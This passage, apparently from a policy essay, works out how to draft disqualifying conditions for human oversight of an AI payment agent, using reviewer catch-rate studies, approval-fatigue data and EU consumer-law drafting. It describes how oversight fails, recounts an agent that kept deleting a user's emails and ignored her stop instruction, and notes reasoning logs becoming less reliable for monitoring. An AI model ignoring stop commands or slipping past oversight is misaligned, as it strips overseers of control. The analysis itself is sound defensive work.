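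Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, give the usual explanation that people see rare targets about as well as common ones but want stronger evidence before reporting them. In several experiments they review, the effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. The invoice reviewer seldom finds out, so the effect may be weaker there. Still, if a company tested its reviewer on a batch in which half the payments were wrong, the reviewer would probably catch a larger share of the errors than in ordinary work.

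The next table applies these catch rates to the four wrong payments the invoice agent prepares each day. It is only an illustration, because nobody measured any of the rates on invoices.

| Who was checking, and for what | Share caught | Wrong payments that would get through per day |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, dangerous commands | 13.6% | 3.5 |
| Programmers, silent defects | 39% | 2.4 |
| Members of the public, actions nobody asked for | 59.6% | 1.6 |
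| Radiologists, cancers at about 1% of cases | 70% | 1.2 |
| Auto mode, dangerous commands | 89% | 0.4 |

Over 250 working days, the company would make about 864 wrong payments at a catch rate of 13.6% and 110 at 89%.

None of these studies shows what catch rate is good enough. That depends on how many wrong payments the company can bear:

> minimum catch rate = 1 − (wrong payments the company can tolerate ÷ wrong payments the agent prepares)

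If the agent prepares four wrong payments a day and the company can tolerate one going through, the reviewer has to catch 75%. If the company can tolerate only one in a five-day week, the reviewer has to catch 19 of 20, or 95%. The human catch rates in the table are all below 75%, and auto mode's is below 95%. A company with the stricter limit probably couldn't rely on better checking alone and would have to reduce the agent's errors or cap its payments.

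The same formula shows that the required catch rate changes with the agent's error rate. Suppose a new version of the agent makes two errors a day instead of four. A company that tolerates one a day now needs a catch rate of only 50%, but the reviewer may also catch a smaller share because errors have become rarer. The company would do better to fix the number of wrong payments that may get through and recalculate the required catch rate whenever the agent changes. A separate threshold for large payments would also help, since the catch rate counts a £20 mistake and a £90,000 mistake equally.

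### Too little time per decision

The company can test its 54 seconds without any study of attention. Suppose it times a careful employee who reads each invoice, compares every field with the proposed payment and looks up the history of the supplier's bank details. A proper check takes three minutes on average. In a six-hour day, one reviewer can do

> 360 minutes ÷ 3 minutes = 120 proper checks.

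The other 280 payments get a partial check or none. If the errors fall evenly across the day's payments, about 2.8 of the four are among those 280. Proper checks can then catch no more than 30% of the errors, so the arrangement fails even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. Checking all 400 payments would take 20 hours a day, which would require four reviewers.

This result depends on the three-minute figure. If 300 of the invoices had a single line and took 30 seconds each, and the other 100 took two minutes each, the total would be 350 minutes, and one reviewer could just manage it with the same average of 54 seconds available per payment. A minimum number of seconds that applied to every company would therefore be a poor threshold. It would be better to treat oversight as unacceptable if the measured time for proper checks adds up to more than the reviewers' working time. The requirement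 would have to state what a proper check includes, or a company could pass by leaving out the slow parts.

Giving reviewers enough time does not guarantee that they will check well. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect once they had found it. Yan's participants took only about eight seconds per action and still blocked more than half of the unwanted ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier effort that tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Forcing them to answer more slowly did not help, and neither did having two people search together. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, increased detection, and they also caused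 more false alarms. Too little time can therefore be a reason to reject an oversight arrangement, but ample time should not be enough to approve one.

The company could keep its single reviewer by sending only doubtful payments for a proper check, up to 120 a day, or 30% of the total. Whether that is enough depends on how well doubtful payments can be identified. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For the two systems to reach the same reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's. At the invoice company, those shares would be about 118 and 157 payments a day, and the reviewer could complete only the first number in six hours.

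### Fatigue, automation bias and lost skill

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. Automation bias, by contrast, can affect a reviewer's first decision of the day as easily as the last.

In the Claude Code trial, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, which suggests how quickly fatigue sets in. At 54 seconds per payment, the invoice reviewer reaches the fiftieth payment after 45 minutes. The trial is a reason to limit how long anyone approves payments without a break, but it doesn't establish 50 as the right limit, because testers who met the command late may have differed from the others and approving commands is a different task from approving payments.

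A visible mistake can make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the drop could be partly chance. If it is real, a reviewer who sees about 99 correct payments for every wrong one may be bad at catching the wrong ones.

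People who tire of prompts also find ways to avoid them. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users had either used a setting that skips permission prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. This suggests treating oversight as unacceptable if the reviewer can switch off the approval step, a condition that an inspector can easily check.

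Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents causes more than short-term fatigue and gradually wears away the attention and expertise the work requires. Some of their evidence comes from work with agents, including Anthropic's account of approval fatigue, complaints from developers who find the work stultifying, and interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues with developers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

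Most of the experimental evidence is older or comes from other systems. Mitchell and colleagues draw on a 1995 study of people who lost track of an automated process and struggled to take over, research into boredom among operators of several unmanned vehicles, and a study of doctors who received repeated computer alerts. On skill loss, they cite an observational study of endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies and an experiment that recorded brain activity while people wrote essays with a language model. These findings make skill loss plausible among people who oversee agents, but they do not show how fast it happens or how many errors it causes.

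A drafter therefore has no basis for a numerical condition on skill, such as a maximum number of months without doing the task by hand. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, which would fit better as a positive duty. Some evidence supports requiring competence in the underlying work. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. By analogy, the company should probably prefer a reviewer who knows invoices to one who knows agents.

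### A high approval rate

Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe commands. A rule disqualifying any arrangement in which the reviewer approves more than, say, 97% of actions might therefore exclude reviewers who were right to approve them.

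A high approval rate alone is not enough to disqualify an arrangement. If 1% of the invoice company's payments are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and would fail that condition. A reviewer who, out of 400 payments, blocked 12 correct ones and approved all four wrong ones would have an approval rate of exactly 97% and pass.

It can do so in combination with the error rate. A reviewer cannot catch more errors than the number of payments they reject, so

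> catch rate ≤ (1 − approval rate) ÷ error rate.

If 1% of the agent's payments are wrong and the reviewer approves 399 of every 400 payments over a long period, the catch rate is at most 0.25% ÷ 1%, or 25%. The company needs 75% if it can tolerate one wrong payment a day, so it can tell that the reviewer falls far short without examining the rejected payments. A lower approval rate doesn't prove that the reviewer catches enough errors. At an approval rate of 99% the limit is 100%, but some or all of the four payments rejected out of every 400 may have been correct. The company also needs a reliable estimate of the agent's error rate, which it could get by thoroughly rechecking a sample of payments.

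Changes in the rejection rate may be more useful than its level. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, and for a reviewer who disagrees with the agent less as the work becomes more complex. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior to meet the measure. A reviewer who knows the company expects a 1% rejection rate can reject four payments at random. These signs could reasonably trigger an investigation, but they should not disqualify an arrangement, because they can easily arise innocently or be faked.

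### Conditions that need no catch rate

Some faults make a whole class of errors impossible to stop, however careful the reviewer is. A drafter can use reasoning to justify treating these faults as disqualifying, and needs studies mainly to confirm that the faults occur.

One such fault is a lack of independent information, which let the forged invoice through. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case of this from a study that asked people to order a pizza through an agent that operates a web browser. One participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the shopping cart, when the cart held only two.

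The researchers then designed a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Presenting the agent's own account better is therefore no substitute for another source. The study did not test such a source, so it does not show how many more errors people would catch with one.

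The condition already derived for bank details, a record that the agent cannot alter, can apply to every fact the reviewer has to verify. Outsiders should not be able to alter that record either. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's information security office, treat oversight itself as a target for attack. A fraudster who could edit the reviewer's record would have little need to deceive the agent.

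Being unable to stop the agent is just as decisive a failure. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Both her precaution and her attempt to stop it were instructions that the agent could fail to follow. Oversight should be unacceptable if stopping the agent depends on the agent's cooperation. One incident does not show how often this happens, but an inspector can test a particular deployment by trying to stop the agent.

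Intervention can also come too late. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) states that a checkpoint that appears after a payment "records consent too late". At the invoice company, it is too late once the bank settles the payment. By the same test, the agent's changes to the supplier register can wait for an afternoon check, provided that no payment relies on them before then.

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Only six clearly described where the checkpoints were and only two clearly described methods of recovery, while 37 clearly described the records the agents kept. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail, and undisclosed safeguards may exist. Even so, an inspector who wants to know whether a check comes in time will usually have to ask the supplier or watch the system work.

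### When software catches more than people

Many requirements, including one on the invoice company's list, count it as a failure if an agent acts without a person's approval. In the Claude Code trial, the arrangement that caught 13.6% of dangerous commands would pass this test, while the one that caught 89% would fail it.

Anthropic's other evidence supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among real sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users could choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

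A common reply is that people and software miss different errors, so a person adds protection even if the software is better on average. This can be checked against the trial's figures. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The number of commands both blocked and the number both allowed can be calculated from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
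|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If either the testers or auto mode could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. At these rates, a full-time reviewer in the invoice example would stop one extra wrong payment about every 44 working days.

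Adding more reviewers has the same problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individual students missed 51% of these cells on average, and a majority vote among seven students appeared to do even worse. Majority voting helps only if the typical voter is right more often than wrong. If the invoice company hires a second reviewer, either reviewer should be able to block a payment alone.

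Letting a person overrule the software also reduces its protection, unless that person has better grounds for the decision than the software had. In another part of Yan's experiment, a language model decided which actions to refer to the user. It referred all seven unwanted actions, but users approved 46% of them. Suppose a program at the invoice company flagged 89% of the wrong payments and the reviewer released 46% of those. Together they would catch about 48% of the wrong payments, and two a day would get through, instead of 0.4 if every flagged payment were blocked.

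Any threshold for an automated check needs a limit on false alarms as well as a minimum catch rate, because a program that blocked every payment would catch every error. If the program could block payments outright and wrongly held 5% of the 396 correct ones, about 20 suppliers a day would wait for their money until somebody looked into it. At three minutes each, the reviewer could check those payments properly in about an hour.

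The reply about different errors is strongest when the reviewer has information the software lacks. The testers and auto mode both judged the text of a command, whereas an invoice reviewer can also phone the supplier. Suppose three of the four daily errors are misread digits and the fourth is a forged invoice that agrees with every document the software can see. A program that catches 89% of the misread digits and no forgeries would let through about 1.3 wrong payments a day. If a reviewer phoned about every change of bank details and caught 70% of the forgeries, the figure would fall to about 0.6, even if the reviewer checked no other payments.

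On this evidence, requiring a person at every step is hard to defend as a way of reducing errors, though it may serve another purpose. Meaningful human involvement under the UK's Article 22A, for instance, does not depend on how many mistakes the software catches. A narrower condition for the invoice company would be that every payment must pass a check that can block it, and that a person must make the check where the software lacks the information to do so. Anthropic makes a similar exception by still recommending that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on.

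## Drafting the requirement

The invoice company has candidate conditions and some evidence about which matter. Its drafter still has to decide how they fit with a general duty, who must prove what, and what happens when a condition holds. EU consumer law is a useful model because for about two decades it has combined a list of practices banned outright with a general duty.

### A model from consumer law

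The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) regulates how traders treat consumers. It contains a general duty, narrower tests for misleading and aggressive conduct, and an annex of practices that are unfair "in all circumstances". An official has to show much less under the annex than under the general duty.

| Part of the directive | What an official has to establish |
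|---|---|
| List of practices that are always unfair | The trader did what the list describes |
| Test for misleading practices | The trader deceived consumers or left out important information, and this was likely to change the average consumer's decision |
| Test for aggressive practices | Harassment, coercion or undue influence was likely to impair the average consumer's freedom of choice significantly and so change a decision |
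| General duty | The practice fell short of the skill and care that people can reasonably expect of a trader, and was likely to distort the average consumer's behaviour materially |

For example, the list includes falsely claiming to be about to close down, so an official who finds a false "closing down" sign doesn't have to show that it influenced anybody. If the sign truthfully announces that the chain is closing some branches, the official has to show that it was likely to mislead customers into buying. The general duty covers tricks that fit neither the list nor the narrower tests.

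An oversight requirement could also include narrower tests of this kind. A regulator might treat oversight as ineffective if reviewers lack the information to recognise a harmful action and this is likely to let such actions through. The directive's test for omissions also covers information that a trader provides unclearly or at the wrong time. A similar test for oversight would cover the 7,230-word log that Passi and Singh described, which was too long for a busy reviewer to use.

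Official evaluations have been fairly positive about the list. The European Commission reported in 2013 that it had given national authorities an effective tool against common practices such as bait advertising and fake free offers, according to a summary by the European Parliament. A Commission review published in 2024 concluded that consumer laws built on principles had provided enough certainty for a diverse market, but it also found gaps and legal uncertainty. The announcement of that review, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), put the cost of harmful online practices to consumers at at least €7.9 billion a year and named insufficient enforcement as one of the problems. These findings do not separate the effect of the list from that of the general duty.

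On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), that would keep both and add rules on matters such as manipulative interfaces, addictive design and influencer marketing. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal contains nearly twenty new obligations, and breaching any one would be unfair in itself. The list would also gain a section on deceptive design. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported shortly before the proposal was published that a draft named ten such practices. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the directive still applies.

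Many manipulative interfaces could already breach the general duty. The Commission's decision to list some of them suggests that the duty was not enough in practice. But a longer list will not help much if the main problem is that authorities rarely enforce the law.

### Choices for each condition

A drafter first has to decide whether the list is closed or open. The European Parliament and Council chose a closed list of banned practices for the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, so any other practice can be found unfair only after a case-by-case assessment. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held that Belgium could not keep a general ban on combined offers, in which a customer gets one product by buying another, because the practice was not on the list. National governments evidently wanted more bans than the list contained, and the European Parliament's *Report on the implementation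 of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive 2005/29/EC* asked the Commission to look into national prohibitions outside it.

An open list, with a phrase such as "including", lets an inspector treat similar unlisted faults as disqualifying. This is risky if a single fault can stop an agent, because a company could not know in advance what would stop its agent. The invoice company would do better with a closed list and a separate general duty. It would then know which faults are disqualifying, but could not assume that everything else is acceptable.

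The drafter next chooses between automatic disqualification and a presumption that oversight is ineffective unless the deployer proves otherwise. The EU list prohibits practices automatically. One item forbids telling consumers they have won a prize if they must pay anything to claim it, and in 2012 the Court of Justice held that this applies even if they pay only for a stamp. A drafter should be this strict only about features that a sound arrangement is very unlikely to have. A low rejection rate can support a presumption but not automatic disqualification, because the reviewer may have little to reject.

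Automatic conditions also need to assign the burden of proof, because people may disagree about the facts. Under Article 12 of the directive, authorities can require a trader to back up a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak. An inspector could use the same power to reject a company's claim that it checks every payment if the company cannot produce a log.

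Conditions should describe observable facts where possible, and listing a condition does not make it observable. Of two items on the EU list, an official can find out whether a shop is closing, but it is harder to decide whether an insurer has asked for documents that "could not reasonably be considered relevant" to a claim. For the invoice agent, "the reviewer has too little time" is a judgement, but an inspector can measure whether "the required checks take longer than the reviewers' working hours". If the drafter uses the word "meaningful", it belongs in the general duty.

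The drafter also has to decide whether the deployer's knowledge or intent matters. Five of the 31 items on the original EU list depend on the trader's purpose. One of them covers showing customers a defective sample in order to sell them something else. Otherwise, authorities can order a trader to stop without proving intention or negligence. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban some personalised advertising only where the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor, and traders would not have to collect more data to find out. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this ban is narrower than the headlines suggest.

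A condition that applied only to known faults would give a finance director another reason not to look for them. It is probably better to require the company to change its arrangement whether or not anyone knew about the fault, and to consider knowledge only when deciding whether anyone faces a penalty.

The drafter's last choice is what happens when the agent breaches the requirement. Stopping the agent prevents further wrong payments but may leave 400 invoices a day unpaid. A milder response is to release each payment only after a person has properly checked it. One reviewer has time to check 120 payments a day properly, so the backlog would grow by 280 a day, or 1,400 in a working week.

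The company may be able to narrow the agent's permissions to fit the fault. If the reviewer has no reliable record of bank details, for instance, the company could keep paying accounts that have not changed for a year and hold payments to the rest. A report may be enough for a fault that somebody found in a test and fixed the same day. The directive also lets authorities prohibit an unfair practice before it begins. This power would be even more useful for agents, because nobody depends on an agent before its launch.

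### How people read lists

Lawyers in English-speaking countries use two old rules of interpretation that can change the effect of a list. Under one, *expressio unius*, naming some things may imply that others are excluded. In 1831 an English court ruled that a local tax on property including "coal mines" did not apply to a limestone mine, because the mention of coal mines implied that other mines were exempt.

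Suppose the invoice company's list disqualifies oversight if "the agent can edit the payee or the amount after approval". If the agent can edit the account number, the company could argue that the drafter named two fields and deliberately left out the third. The drafter could address this by adding "or any other detail of the payment".

But a rule called *ejusdem generis* can limit general words after a list to things of the same kind as the listed items. Suppose another condition applies if the agent can alter "invoices, purchase orders, delivery notes or other records". The named items are all documents about a single purchase. The supplier register, which the agent changed in the forged-invoice case, is a permanent database, so the company could argue that "other records" does not cover it.

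The US Supreme Court reasoned in a similar way in 2015. A law passed after the Enron accounting scandal makes it a crime to destroy "any record, document, or tangible object" in order to obstruct an investigation. A fisherman had ordered his crew to throw undersized fish overboard. The Court decided by five votes to four that a fish was not a "tangible object" under this law. The main opinion relied partly on the words "record" and "document" to limit the phrase to objects used to record or preserve information.

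Courts treat both rules as guides, and clear wording overrides them. The drafter could put the general words first, as in "any record that the reviewer uses to check a payment, including the supplier register". An internal auditor who has never heard of either rule may still reason the same way, so the precaution is worthwhile even in a company policy.

The rules also affect where the general duty should go. If it comes at the end of a list of software faults, as "or is otherwise inadequate", a reader may take it to cover only other software faults, and not problems such as an untrained reviewer. The directive avoids this by stating the general duty in its own paragraph, before the narrower tests and the list.

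### Deeming clauses and negatives

A deeming clause tells readers how to classify something for the purposes of a rule, whatever they would otherwise call it. The phrase "is not to be taken to be" usually signals one, as in the UK power to list cases that do not count as meaningful human involvement. The invoice company could write:

> Approval of a batch of payments is not to be taken to be approval of each payment in it.

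A deeming clause like this prevents anyone from evading the requirement by relabelling a day's payments as one batch, and it avoids arguments about what "approval" ordinarily means. The drafter should limit the clause to its purpose with words such as "for the purposes of this requirement". Otherwise a manager might use it to discipline a reviewer for failing to approve payments, even though the company introduced the batches.

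Deeming clauses are one way to carry out a proposal in *Case Law, Systematic Law, and a Very Modest Suggestion* (Stumpff Morrison, 2013). The paper argues that a drafter can never specify every case, because the edge of a rule, like a coastline, shows more detail the closer anyone looks. It recommends a vague default standard together with stated outcomes for the situations most likely to arise. These outcomes act as invented precedents that people can consult before any real dispute. They can be favourable or unfavourable, but for AI agents the unfavourable ones seem safer, because Morse's work suggests that companies and auditors will settle on any arrangement that a regulator has declared safe.

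Negative wording makes a text harder to read. The US Office of the Federal Register, which publishes federal regulations, advises drafters to express ideas positively when they can do so accurately. It accepts a negative in a warning, such as a sign telling people not to walk on the grass, but advises against several in one sentence. A disqualifying condition is a kind of warning, so one negative is reasonable, but a second negative within the condition makes it harder to follow.

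Restating the requirement "No payment may leave the account unless the reviewer has not objected" in positive terms shows that it allows any payment about which the reviewer stays silent. The drafter may have meant the much stricter rule that a payment may leave only after the reviewer has approved it.

Removing a double negative can also change the meaning. "The reviewer has no record of bank details that the agent cannot alter" is accurate but hard to follow. "The agent can alter every record of bank details that the reviewer has" is easier, but a company whose reviewer has no record at all could claim that the condition does not apply. A safer version, "The reviewer has no record of bank details, or has only records that the agent can alter," covers both cases.

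### A clause for the invoice agent

The company's full requirement might read as follows. The schedule it mentions is a separate page that sets out what a reviewer has to check and for which payments.

> 1. Oversight of the invoice agent must be effective at stopping wrong and duplicate payments before the bank settles them.
>
> 2. Oversight is ineffective, whatever its other merits, if any of these conditions is met:
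>
> (a) a payment can leave the company's account without passing a check that can block it;
>
> (b) the reviewer has no record of suppliers' bank details, or has only records that the agent can alter;
>
> (c) stopping the agent depends on the agent's cooperation;
>
> (d) the reviewer needs permission to stop the agent;
>
> (e) the checks in the schedule take more hours than the reviewers work.
>
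> 3. Oversight counts as ineffective if checks block fewer than three in every 400 payments over a month, unless the company proves that on average no more than one wrong payment a day gets through.
>
> 4. A condition also applies to any arrangement that avoids its wording but leaves the same risk.
>
> 5. The absence of these conditions does not prove that oversight is effective.
>
> 6. While clause 2 or 3 applies, the company may send only payments that a person has fully checked, and the finance director must inform the board.
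>
> 7. The board must review clauses 2 and 3 by 1 June 2027, and within a month of any wrong payment above £10,000.

The company would fail today because the agent can edit the supplier register and the reviewer has no other record of bank details. It would have a second failure if a halt still needs the finance director's permission, and a third if the schedule requires a full check of all 400 payments, which one reviewer does not have time to do.

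### Criticising the clause line by line

One objection to clause 1 is that it brings back the vagueness the list was supposed to remove. The finance director and an inspector may still disagree about what counts as "effective".

One reply is that fewer cases depend on the vague word when there is a list. Nobody has to debate whether oversight is "effective" when the reviewer cannot stop the agent. The five conditions also give some idea of how serious a fault has to be to count. Disputes would then mostly concern unusual cases, where the alternative to a vague duty is no duty at all.

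The reply is convincing only if somebody enforces the duty. If inspectors check only the five conditions, companies will treat the list as the whole requirement. A breach of clause 2 restricts payments at once, but the draft attaches no consequence to a breach of clause 1 alone, which is a serious gap. The drafter could fill it with an order to improve by a certain date. A company would then not be penalized for misjudging a word that reasonable people interpret differently, which would make enforcement fairer and so perhaps more likely.

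Clause 1 also leaves out late payments, so a company that blocked every payment would comply. Adding "without delaying valid payments" would help, though the company would have to say how much delay it could accept.

Clause 2(a), on payments that bypass every check, is easy to test but sets no standard for the check. Software that only confirmed the amount was not blank would satisfy it. The drafter could instead require a check listed in the schedule. Clause 2(b) would have exposed the weakness behind the forged invoice, but it does not require the reviewer to look at the independent record, and it does not cover a record that an outside fraudster can alter.

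Clause 2(c), on the agent's cooperation, needs little interpretation because an inspector can ask whether the company can cut off the agent's access to the payment system. Clause 2(d) is deliberately blunt, so a company fails even if its duty manager always gives permission within a minute. A more exact version would apply only if the reviewer "cannot normally" get permission before the bank settles, but somebody would then have to decide what is normal. The blunt version seems better here because a company can easily let reviewers stop the agent themselves.

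Clause 2(e) depends heavily on the schedule. If the finance director can shorten the schedule, the company can pass by deleting the bank-details check, so someone outside the finance department should approve any change. If the schedule requires full checks only for doubtful payments, the company may pass with one reviewer. The general duty then covers whether the right payments go to that reviewer.

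Clause 3 requires three blocked payments in 400 because the agent prepares four wrong ones and the company tolerates one. If a new version of the agent makes only two errors a day, the presumption applies even when the reviewer catches both. The company can rebut it by rechecking a sample of approved payments and showing that almost none are wrong. Meeting the threshold doesn't prove that the reviewer catches errors, because the blocked payments may have been correct.

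The avoidance rule in clause 4 depends on an arrangement's effects, regardless of motive. A rule against arrangements "made in order to avoid" a condition would require evidence of what managers intended and would miss workarounds the agent finds for itself. The proposed Digital Fairness Act has a comparable provision, which *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes as an outright ban on conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules.

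This makes the list less certain, because "the same risk" is a matter of judgement. Suppose the reviewer needs no permission to stop the agent but must first complete a form that takes an hour. Most people would agree that the risk is the same, but they might disagree if the form took three minutes. The company could reduce the uncertainty by letting managers ask internal audit for a ruling before they introduce a new arrangement.

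Clause 5 is meant to stop auditors from reporting that oversight is acceptable just because they found no listed fault. But people can ignore it without consequence. It would be stronger if it also required every audit report to state what the auditor did not test, such as how many wrong payments the reviewer catches.

The restriction on payments in clause 6 does not suit every fault. If payments can bypass all checks, an instruction to send only checked payments is useless, and the company has to remove the agent's access to the payment system. In other cases the restriction may be too severe, and the backlog of 280 payments a day would give the finance director a strong reason to overlook a fault. A better version would set a separate restriction for each condition.

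The £10,000 trigger in clause 7 is a compromise. The company tolerates one wrong payment a day, so reviewing each one would mean about 250 reviews a year. But a fraudster could take £9,000 ten times without triggering a review. The clause should also apply the trigger to the total of related payments.

### Revising the list

A list can change slowly if only the legislature may amend it. The EU's 2005 list had no additions until 2019, when new entries brought it to 35 practices by EU Monitor's count. The new entries included fake reviews and the resale of event tickets that a trader had bought using software to get round purchase limits. A 2024 directive added a dozen more, mainly on environmental claims and product durability, which have applied since September 2026.

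Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, the Commission itself could add deceptive designs to the list or modify those already on it, through a delegated act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a dispute is likely about whether EU law allows this, because the legislature may not delegate the essential elements of a law. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power but want it to cover the whole list, since unfair practices also develop offline.

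At the invoice company, the board or internal audit could add conditions, and the reviewer should be able to propose them. The finance director should not be able to remove a condition alone, because the finance department benefits from faster payments. If a danger is urgent, internal audit could add a condition that expires after three months unless the board confirms it.

After an incident, somebody should first check whether a listed condition was present. If it was, the list was adequate and the company failed to apply it, so adding another condition will not help. If none was present, the list may need a new condition, but it should not describe the incident too literally. After the forged invoice, a drafter might write that oversight is ineffective if "the agent can edit the supplier register". That condition would disqualify a company where somebody phones the supplier about every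 change. It would also miss a fraud in which a careless employee entered the new details. Before adopting a condition, the drafter could test it on several arrangements that work well to see whether any would fail.

Incidents at other companies and faults caught before they cause a loss should prompt the same questions. So should a new model, wider permissions or a much larger workload, because any of these can make a condition outdated even if no incident has occurred.

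Gillette (1997), in *Rules and Reversibility*, explains how a rule can become outdated. A rule names a fact that usually accompanies what lawmakers care about, and that connection can weaken. A speed limit of 60 miles per hour may be right until better cars and roads make 80 safe. Judges have little reason to ask whether a precise rule still serves its purpose, but they must consider that purpose each time they apply a duty to drive at a "reasonable" speed.

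Stale rules can also be hard to remove. Gillette argues that people who benefit from a rule will fight harder to keep it than others will to gain something new. A company that sells approval screens, for example, would have good reason to defend a condition that requires one. Gillette also argues that few people will go to the trouble of replacing a rule that is good enough. Small changes meet less resistance than repeal, so a list of conditions is likely to grow.

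The speed limit became too strict, but an outdated condition can also become too lenient. Suppose the company had written that oversight is ineffective if a halt needs more than two hours to take effect, because its bank settled payments after two hours. The company's halt takes 115 minutes. If the bank starts settling payments within seconds, the company still passes, although its halt now comes too late to save any money. A requirement that a halt take effect before the bank settles payments would have stayed accurate.

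Some conditions inevitably depend on current technology. For example, a drafter might disqualify any arrangement in which the reviewer cannot read the agent's reasoning. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable basis for monitoring. A company could meet the condition by keeping a complete log of the agent's reasoning, but learn less from the log with each new model.

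Expiry dates would deal with some of this, since a condition would lapse unless somebody justified it again. They suit conditions that rest on a measurement or on how a particular model behaves, such as the threshold of three blocked payments in 400. They would be dangerous for the disqualifying condition that a payment can leave without any check, which could lapse because the board was too busy to renew it.

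## Testing whether a disqualifying condition holds

Once the invoice company adopts its requirement, it has to show that no disqualifying condition applies, and an assessor, such as an internal auditor or a regulator's inspector, has to check. This is fairly straightforward for the five conditions in the draft's second clause.

| Oversight is ineffective if... | What the company can show | How an assessor can try to prove it wrong |
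|---|---|---|
| a payment can leave without passing a check that can block it | A list of every person and program with permission to release money | Try to release a small payment by each route |
| the reviewer has no record of bank details, or only records the agent can alter | The permissions on the record | Log in as the agent and try to change an entry |
| stopping the agent depends on its cooperation | A way to cut off the agent's access to the payment system | Cut off access while the agent is halfway through a batch |
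| the reviewer needs permission to stop the agent | The written procedure | Ask the reviewer to stop it on an ordinary afternoon, without warning any manager |
| the scheduled checks take more hours than the reviewers work | Timings of each check | Time the checks again on invoices picked at random |

Like a clean payment log, a failed attempt proves less than a successful one, because the company's list of routes may leave out a forgotten standing instruction at the bank.

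The general duty to stop wrong and duplicate payments is harder to check, because no single attempt can show whether oversight is effective. The company needs what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument that combines several kinds of evidence.

### A safety case for the invoice agent

Safety cases spread after disasters such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example for an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and each term refers to a document that defines it. Below this is one claim for each known hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The developer keeps dividing claims into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly.

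The invoice company could build a small case in the same way. Suppose it has fixed its known faults. The reviewer now has a history of bank details that the agent cannot edit, can halt the agent alone, and fully checks only doubtful payments, up to 120 a day. The top claim might be:

> With the current agent and up to 400 invoices a day, oversight keeps wrong, duplicate and late payments within the limits the board has set.

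Three of the claims below it come from the hazards the company listed at the start of its hazard analysis. The fourth is that the list is complete enough.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No more than one payment a day has the wrong payee or amount | A test of how many known errors the reviewer stops, and a recheck of a week's approved payments |
| The company pays no invoice twice | The payment system refused all 50 duplicates that a tester submitted |
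| The company pays valid invoices by their due date | Payment dates for the past three months |
| The agent creates no other serious hazard | Two people's separate hazard analyses, the past year's incidents and an interview with the reviewer |

The completeness claim matters most because, if it is wrong, the company has a hazard that nobody is controlling, and the evidence for the other three claims doesn't bear on that hazard. An error in the claim about duplicates leaves the company with one badly controlled hazard that it at least knows about.

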